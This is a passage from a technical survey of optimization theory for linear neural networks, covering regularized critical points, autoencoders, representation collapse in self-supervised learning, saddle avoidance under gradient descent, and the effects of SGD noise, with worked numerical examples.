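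Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classify every critical point for any target and any widths. At a critical point all the layers are balanced, up to a rescaling if their penalties differ, and each kept component obeys the equation of a chain with its own strength σ_i. With three or more layers, this equation has up to two positive solutions, like the barrier and the minimum in the chain. The type of the critical point follows from three facts:

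- If some kept component takes the smaller solution, or the network keeps a weaker component and drops a stronger one, the point is a strict saddle.
- If the network keeps its strongest components and all of them take the larger solution, the point is a local minimum. It is global only if no single component would do better at another solution or at zero.
- Non-strict saddles exist only at the borderline values of λ where the two solutions for some component merge. With three layers these are λ = 3(σ_i/4)^{4/3}.

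For M = diag(3, 2, 1) and a network with three layers and two units in each hidden layer, the local minima at λ = 0.1 keep no components, only the one with singular value 3, or the two with singular values 3 and 2. The table compares them with the balanced points that keep the same components when there is no penalty.

| Components kept | Loss at λ = 0 | Type at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Type at λ = 0.1 |
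|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | non-strict saddle | 7 | false minimum |
| 3 | 2.5 | non-strict saddle | 2.81 | false minimum |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | global minimum | 1.04 | global minimum |

The size of the initial weights can decide which minimum the flow reaches. Suppose the layers start aligned with the components whose singular values are 3 and 2, and all the weights involved equal a. The network learns a component only if a starts above a barrier, which is about 0.033 for the larger component and 0.050 for the smaller. It learns nothing from a = 0.02, only the larger component from a = 0.04, and both from a = 0.06. Local minima are stable, so initial weights close enough to these lead to the same losses.

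With the penalty, the flow therefore converges to the false minimum with loss 2.81 from a set of starting points with positive volume. This does not settle whether the unpenalised flow can converge to a saddle with loss 2.5 from such a set, because the barriers move towards zero as λ does.

Away from the borderline values, every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle, so almost every start leads to a local minimum. Chen, Jiang and Wang show in *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) that, except at these values, gradient descent converges exponentially near every critical point if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. With two layers, the borderline values are those where λ equals one of the σ_i. In the toy example with s = λ and x = y, the weights shrink only like 1/√(2t).

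### Autoencoders: what the penalty breaks and what it leaves

In the linear autoencoder, the penalty is preserved only by orthogonal matrices G, which rotate or reflect the hidden units. Kunin and colleagues prove that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every critical point, although the two are not tied during training. Each principal direction the network keeps has strength 1 − λ/σ_i² in the product of decoder and encoder, where σ_i is now a singular value of the data matrix, and the network drops every direction with σ_i² ≤ λ. For singular values 3, 2 and 1, two hidden units and λ = 2, the strengths are 0.78 and 0.5.

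These effects depend on penalising the layers separately. A penalty on ‖W_2W_1‖² also shrinks the strengths, but the loss then depends only on the product, so the full symmetry remains. With one input and one hidden unit, the origin stays a saddle for every λ.

The remaining rotations mix the principal directions across the hidden units. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) removes them by giving each hidden unit a different penalty, λ_1 < … < λ_k. If λ_k is smaller than the k-th largest variance, each hidden unit at the global minimum carries one principal direction, in decreasing order of variance, and every local minimum is global.

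The flow finds the subspace quickly but the individual directions very slowly. Suppose two hidden units carry the first two directions, with variances v_1 and v_2. At the optimum, the incoming weights of unit i have squared length p_i = 1 − λ_i/v_i, and so do its outgoing weights. Rotating the two units into each other by an angle θ leaves the reconstruction unchanged and raises the penalty by

2(λ_2 − λ_1)(p_1 − p_2) sin²θ.

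Both differences are small when the penalties are small. For variances 3 and 2 and penalties 0.01 and 0.02, the loss rises by at most 0.00013. The Hessian has one eigenvalue no larger than 0.00007 and another of about 12 or more. Because of the small eigenvalue, an error in the rotation takes at least 14,000 time units to shrink by a factor of e, although the reconstruction is almost perfect throughout.

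Larger penalties help only up to a point. Bao and colleagues show that even with the best choice of penalties, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue has a lower bound that grows with the number of hidden units. They get much faster convergence by adding a rotation term to the update, which is then no longer the gradient of any loss.

### Collapse in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. A typical loss pulls together the outputs for two randomly altered versions of the same example and pushes apart the outputs for different examples. The outputs can collapse to a single point or a low-dimensional subspace, and researchers usually treat this as a failure.

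Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, analyse linear models f(x) = Wx. Near W = 0, several common losses have the form

−tr(WBWᵀ) + terms of fourth order,

where the matrix B depends on the loss. Along an eigenvector of B with a positive eigenvalue, the loss falls as W grows, so the collapsed state is unstable. If every eigenvalue is negative, W = 0 is a minimum. The two-layer loss with weight decay has the same shape along x = y, with s − λ in place of the eigenvalue.

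Let A be the covariance of the data and C the covariance of the random alterations, and suppose they share eigenvectors, with eigenvalues a_i and c_i. For the InfoNCE loss, the attraction between altered versions cancels part of the repulsion, so B = A and the model does not collapse. For SimCLR's version of the loss with N examples, B = A − C/N, so direction i collapses if c_i/N is at least a_i. Weight decay of strength γ subtracts γ from every eigenvalue of B, so even with InfoNCE the model loses every direction whose variance is at most γ.

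If the fourth-order terms have the same form as for Gaussian data, every local minimum has the highest rank that the positive eigenvalues of B and the layer sizes allow, and critical points of lower rank are saddles.

Ziyin and colleagues also weight the repulsion in InfoNCE by a factor β, which makes collapse easy to control. Their expansion gives B = βA − (1 − β)C, although the paper omits the β in front of A. With β = ½, a direction collapses when the alterations vary along it at least as much as the data do. Collapse can be useful, because alterations aimed at an irrelevant feature remove it from the representation, which improved predictions in a small regression task.

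Rescaling the outputs to a fixed average length rules out complete collapse in this model, but adding a constant vector b to the output makes collapse possible again, because a constant output can satisfy the length condition. In a ResNet18 and a vision transformer trained with SimCLR on small images, rescaling the last layer revealed that the loss landscape around zero changed in the same way as in the linear model when the data augmentations became stronger.

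Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, study a cause of collapse other than the shape of the loss near zero. They find no collapse when a model can classify all the data perfectly. If it cannot consistently classify a small fraction of the examples, it slowly collapses after the early gains. Stop-gradient, which treats part of the network's output as a constant when computing the update, allows solutions that do not collapse. A linear student network that learns from a linear teacher behaves the same way.

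Losses designed to prevent collapse may still have zero gradient at the collapsed state. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) proposes a loss that spreads the outputs out, and proves that exact collapse is a stationary point of that loss. Adding noise to the outputs gives each sample an update along the collapsed directions, but these updates average to zero.

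*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) describes collapsed outputs as a local optimum of InfoNCE because the gradient vanishes there. But the gradient also vanishes at saddles, and in the linear model above the collapsed state is unstable under this loss. In the paper's experiments, the outputs collapsed onto a line at a learning rate of 1 because the repulsion between different examples overshot. Gradient flow has no step size, so it cannot overshoot in this way.

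## Gradient descent and noise in place of the flow

Real training takes steps of finite size and usually computes each gradient from a random part of the data. Most of the theory still holds if the steps are small enough. Random noise can help the weights leave a saddle sooner, but the noise in stochastic gradients vanishes at some low-rank saddles and can even pull the weights towards them.

### Why the step should be invertible

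Gradient descent repeats the map g(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). Near a critical point, g multiplies a displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue h by about 1 − ηh. If h is negative, this factor exceeds 1 for every step size, so strict saddles repel gradient descent just as they repel the flow. As before, the set of points that never leave a small ball around a strict saddle has volume zero.

The avoidance proof then traces these points back to their starting points. The flow can be run backwards, but a gradient step may send many points to the same place. Suppose that in a ball away from a strict saddle p the loss equals ‖θ − p‖²/(2η) plus a constant, where η is the step size. The gradient there is (θ − p)/η, so a single step takes every point of the ball to p. The set of starting points that end at the saddle then has positive volume.

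The usual way to exclude this is to assume that no Hessian eigenvalue anywhere exceeds some constant B in absolute value. If η is below 1/B, the derivative of g, which is I − ηH, is invertible everywhere. Linear networks violate the assumption because their loss is a polynomial of degree four or more. In the toy example ½(xy − 1)², the Hessian at (x, x) has the eigenvalue 3x² − 1, which grows without limit as x increases. For η = 0.1, this eigenvalue equals 1/η at x ≈ 1.91, so I − ηH is singular there.

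Gradient descent can still avoid the saddle from almost every start if its map has a few singular points. In the toy example, each step multiplies x + y by 1 + η(1 − xy), so points with xy = 1 + 1/η land on the line y = −x. For small steps and small weights, points on this line converge to the saddle at the origin. For η = 0.1, the point (√11, √11) reaches the saddle in one step. These extra starts form a curve, which has zero area.

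*A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) requires only that I − ηH be invertible at almost every point. For any loss with continuous second derivatives, this holds for almost every step size η. In the ball example, every step size but one maps the ball to a scaled copy of itself instead of a single point.

For linear networks with three or more layers, the matrix I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss, is invertible for almost all weights at every step size η. Its determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and it equals 1 when all the weights are zero, because H is zero there. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. With two layers, the same argument works unless 1/η is a singular value of XYᵀ.

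Large steps can still prevent convergence. In the toy example, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a global minimum is h = x² + y², which is at least 2. If η is greater than 1, then 1 − ηh is below −1 at every global minimum, so the minima repel gradient descent too.

### Step sizes for linear networks

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, work out how small the steps must be. The main difficulty is that gradient descent does not conserve the imbalance. If G_j is the gradient with respect to W_j, the first-order changes cancel as they do for the flow, but each step adds

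η²(G_{j+1}ᵀG_{j+1} − G_jG_jᵀ).

In the toy example, each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)².

The total drift stays bounded because the loss can only fall so far. If η is small compared with the curvature, each step lowers the loss by at least cη‖∇L‖² for some c > 0. The sum of η‖∇L‖² over all steps is then at most L_0/c, where L_0 is the initial loss, so the changes in the imbalance add up to at most a constant times ηL_0. Small steps therefore keep the imbalance below a chosen bound δ. In terms of largest singular values, this bounds every layer:

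‖W_j‖² ≤ ‖W‖^{2/N} + (N+1)²δ.

Bounded layers have bounded curvature, which is what the argument assumed in the first place. The proof avoids circularity by induction over the steps.

For a balanced start and XXᵀ of full rank, gradient descent converges to a critical point if the step sizes η_k have an infinite sum and, for some δ > 0, all satisfy

η_k ≤ 2δ/(4L_0 + δB), with

B = 2eNK^{N−1}‖X‖² + √e NK^{N/2−1}‖XYᵀ‖,

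K = M^{2/N} + (N+1)²δ,

M = (√(2L_0) + ‖Y‖)/σ_min(X).

Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value and σ_min is the smallest. A similar condition covers unbalanced starts. The infinite sum ensures that the steps do not shrink too quickly for the weights to reach a critical point.

The bound on the step size is conservative. In the toy example, starting from x = y = 0.1, the best choice of δ is about 0.14 and gives a bound of 0.038, although gradient descent converges for steps up to nearly 1. The bound shrinks roughly like 1/N³ with depth N, not exponentially. For networks with 70 inputs, 70 outputs and a target of rank two, it was about 8 × 10⁻⁴ for two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for five. Training converged at these step sizes and at some larger ones, but diverged at much larger ones.

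Nguegnang and colleagues study gradient descent from a bounded set of starting points, using the same step sizes for all of them. The step sizes must be constant or shrink to zero no faster than 1/k, where k is the step number. From almost every start in the set, gradient descent then reaches the same kind of critical point as the flow, which is a global minimum for two-layer networks and a best approximation of some undetermined rank for deeper networks.

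### Step sizes that shrink

If the step size η_k changes, gradient descent applies a different map at each step. As η_k tends to zero, the maps tend to the identity, and the factor 1 + η_k|h| by which a saddle repels the weights tends to 1. But standard theorems need this factor to stay above some fixed number greater than 1 at every step.

For shrinking step sizes, Nguegnang and colleagues appear to rely on a 2019 theorem about gradient descent. Muşat and Boumal report that its authors have confirmed that the proof covers only isolated saddles, whereas the saddles of linear networks typically form continuous families. The new theorem also covers saddles that are not isolated.

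Near a saddle, let μ_k be a factor by which step k at least stretches the unstable directions, and let ε_k measure how far the step may deviate from a linear map. The theorem requires, among other things, that

Σ ε_k/(μ_k − 2ε_k) = ∞.

For gradient descent with shrinking steps, one can take μ_k = 1 + cη_k and ε_k = cη_k/5, so the condition reduces to the step sizes having an infinite sum. The total stretching over all steps is then infinite, and a path can stay near the saddle only if it starts in a set of volume zero. This set changes from step to step.

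Suppose the negative eigenvalue is −1. With η_k = 1/(k+1), starting at k = 0, the first n steps multiply a displacement by n + 1. A displacement of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about a million steps to reach size 1, compared with 145 steps at a constant η = 0.1. With η_k = 1/(k+1)², whose sum is finite, the total growth factor never exceeds 3.7, and gradient descent stalls near the saddle.

The maps must also share their stable and unstable directions. Muşat and Boumal show why with two linear maps, one with rows (0, 0) and (−1/5, 2), the other with rows (198, 1/5) and (0, 2). Each has an eigenvalue of 2, so each on its own pushes almost every point away from the origin. But applying the second map twice and then the first, then repeating those three steps, sends every point of the plane to the origin. Gradient descent avoids the problem because the matrices I − η_kH all have the same eigenvectors.

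Their result covers constant steps and steps of the form η_0/(k+1)^γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1, for almost every η_0. In linear networks, the determinant argument extends this to every η_0 for which the steps satisfy the bound of Nguegnang and colleagues, which for two layers keeps η below 1/‖XYᵀ‖. The theorem requires step sizes chosen in advance, so it does not apply to methods that adapt them during training.

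### Random kicks

Avoidance theorems for gradient descent, like those for the flow, do not bound the time spent near a saddle. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) bounds this time by occasionally adding noise. Whenever the gradient is small and no noise has been added recently, the algorithm moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position, then continues with ordinary gradient descent. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, it stops and returns the weights from before the random move.

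Let ℓ bound the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues, let ρ bound how fast the Hessian changes, and let d be the number of weights. With high probability, the algorithm finds a point where the gradient is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). The number of steps is at most of order

ℓ(L_0 − L_min)/ε² · log⁴ d,

where L_min is the lowest value of the loss and the logarithm also contains the other constants. Gradient descent without kicks needs ℓ(L_0 − L_min)/ε² steps just to find a small gradient. An earlier bound for gradient descent with noise grew at least like d⁴. Going from a thousand weights to a million multiplies d⁴ by 10¹² but log⁴ d by only 16.

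The proof bounds the volume of the set of kicks that fail to escape the saddle. These kicks form a thin, possibly curved band across the direction of steepest escape. If two points in the ball differ along that direction by more than a tiny amount, their separation grows exponentially, so at least one of them escapes. In a ball of radius r in d dimensions, most of the volume lies within about r/√d of any plane through the centre, so the band must be much thinner than r/√d to contain only a small share of the volume. Since the separation grows exponentially, thinning the band by a factor of √d adds only a logarithmic number of steps.

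In the toy example with η = 0.1, gradient descent started exactly at the origin never moves. After a kick of radius 0.001, the displacement along (1, 1) is typically around 0.0005 and takes about 70 steps to reach 0.5. About one kick in 800 leaves this displacement below 10⁻⁶, and even from 10⁻⁶, reaching 0.5 takes only about 140 steps.

Kicks also remove the exponential delay in the example of Du and colleagues. A kick at each saddle brings the coordinates needed for later escapes back up to a small fixed size, so every escape takes about as long as the first.

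For matrix factorisation, Jin and colleagues take the loss ½‖UUᵀ − A‖², where A has rank k and U has k columns. This loss, too, has no global bound on its curvature, but they show that even with kicks U never grows far beyond the larger of its initial size and the square root of A's largest singular value. From the saddle U = 0, the algorithm needs a number of steps of order

kκ⁴ log⁴(dκ) + κ log(σ_k/ε),

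where κ = σ_1/σ_k is the ratio of the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of A, d is now the size of A, and ε is the final distance from the set of minima. The first term is the time to get near a global minimum and the second the time for the final approach. They suspect that a finer analysis would reduce the power κ⁴.

Kicks do not solve the problem of non-strict saddles. At the origin of the chain ½(xyz − 1)², the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so the origin already satisfies the algorithm's criterion for a solution. A small kick can lower the loss only at third order, and the algorithm can return the saddle.

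### Stochastic gradients near low rank

The noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) varies with direction. The gradient for a single example with respect to one layer contains the other layers as factors, just as the full gradient does. If a hidden unit has zero incoming and zero outgoing weights, every example gives it a zero gradient, so the noise never moves it. The noise also cannot separate two units with identical weights.

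Close to such a configuration, the noise is roughly proportional to the unit's weights, which can make the saddle attract SGD instead of repelling it. In the toy network, let the input be 1 and the target t be 3 or −2 with equal probability. The average target is ½, so gradient flow leaves the origin along (1, 1) at rate ½. Near the origin, each SGD step multiplies x + y by about 1 + ηt. With η = 0.1, the factors are 1.3 and 0.8. Their product is 1.04, so x + y typically grows. With η = 0.4, the factors are 2.2 and 0.2. Their product is 0.44, so x + y typically shrinks, as does x − y, and weights that start close enough to the origin converge to it with high probability. As η increases, x + y switches from typically growing to typically shrinking at η = 1/6.

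Feng Chen, Kunin, Yamamura and Ganguli named this kind of attraction stochastic collapse in a 2023 paper. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as gradient noise drawing SGD towards sets of weights that correspond to simpler subnetworks. The noise produces a drift that pulls weights towards zero and makes neurons vanish or become redundant.

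### One-way jumps under weight decay

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, prove a related effect for matrix completion in linear networks with at least three layers and weight decay. The loss then has local minima of several ranks, and gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization can converge to any of them. A small enough penalty λ lets training avoid minima whose rank is too low to fit the known entries, but there is no similar remedy for minima whose rank is higher than necessary.

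At each step, SGD picks one known entry at random and updates the weights to fit it, while weight decay shrinks them. Weight decay leaves the fit slightly off at every minimum, so the noise persists there, whereas without weight decay the noise would be zero at any minimum that fits every entry.

For each r, Wang and Jacot define a set B_r of weights that are bounded, nearly balanced and close to rank r or less. If λ and the step size are small enough, SGD never leaves B_r once inside, and for r ≥ 1 it enters B_r with probability 1 from any starting point. It cannot leave because, with three or more layers, fitting the data increases a tiny singular value more slowly than weight decay shrinks it. The same mechanism makes the origin a false minimum.

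SGD can enter B_r through an unlikely run of samples. If all the samples over a long stretch come from the same r rows of the matrix, the output weights for the other rows receive no gradient from the data and decay almost to zero. This happens with probability at least (r/m)^T, where m is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is of order 1/(λη), up to logarithmic factors.

This guarantee is extremely weak. For a 2 × 2 matrix with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, weight decay shrinks the weights by 4% per step, so a hundredfold reduction takes 113 steps. With r = 1, the formula gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁴. In an experiment with these settings and a three-layer network, however, SGD jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot also branched off runs with a smaller penalty and step size to fit the data precisely. Only the runs that branched off after the jump got the missing entry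 right. In another experiment, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

Since the theorem includes r = 1, SGD with small enough λ and η eventually approaches rank one or less, even if the data require a higher rank. Training must last long enough to remove the excess rank but stop before it removes rank the data require. Wang and Jacot also note that the waiting time can be extremely long, and that shuffling the data, so that each entry appears once per pass, may prevent the runs of samples needed to lower the rank. The usual approximation of SGD by uniform Gaussian noise would miss this one-way loss of rank, since such noise can also raise the rank again.

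### Noise along the staircase

For training that starts from small weights and learns the components one after another, Corlouer and colleagues approximate SGD by a stochastic differential equation. They assume Gaussian inputs with XXᵀ replaced by its average, the identity, a fresh sample at every step, and weights that stay balanced and aligned with the target. A component with target s and current strength w then fluctuates with variance per unit of time

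βN²(2(s − w)² + τ²)w^{4(N−1)/N},

where β is the step size divided by the batch size and τ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. Without noise in the targets, the fluctuations vanish both at w = 0 and at w = s. They are largest when w/s = 2(N−1)/(3N−2), which is ½ for two layers and 0.6 for four. A peak in the noise therefore shows that the network is in the middle of learning a component.

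The experiments mainly used networks with 12 × 12 layers and a target with singular values 1, 0.7 and 0.4, with one example per step and η = 0.005. SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent, and the noise peaked as each component was being learned, even though the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. The first component settled at its true value when the targets were exact, but kept fluctuating around it when they were noisy.

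SGD was much slower than the approximation predicted, however. It needed about 200 time units to learn all the components, compared with about 30 in simulations of the differential equation. The paper's formula for the drift caused by noise cannot explain this, and it also contains an error. With two layers it gives a positive drift at w = 0, where all the gradients vanish. For a single component in a two-layer network, a direct calculation gives the drift βw(2(s − w)² + τ²), which is zero there. While w is small, it typically grows at the rate

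2s − β(2s² + τ²).

For s = 1, β = 0.005 and exact targets, this is 1.99 instead of 2, so the noise in this equation hardly delays learning.

The same formula shows when noise can make a component collapse. For small s, the rate is negative when s is below about βτ²/2. With β = 0.005 and τ² = 0.1, the noise level in one of the experiments, that threshold is 0.00025, far below the weakest component of 0.4.
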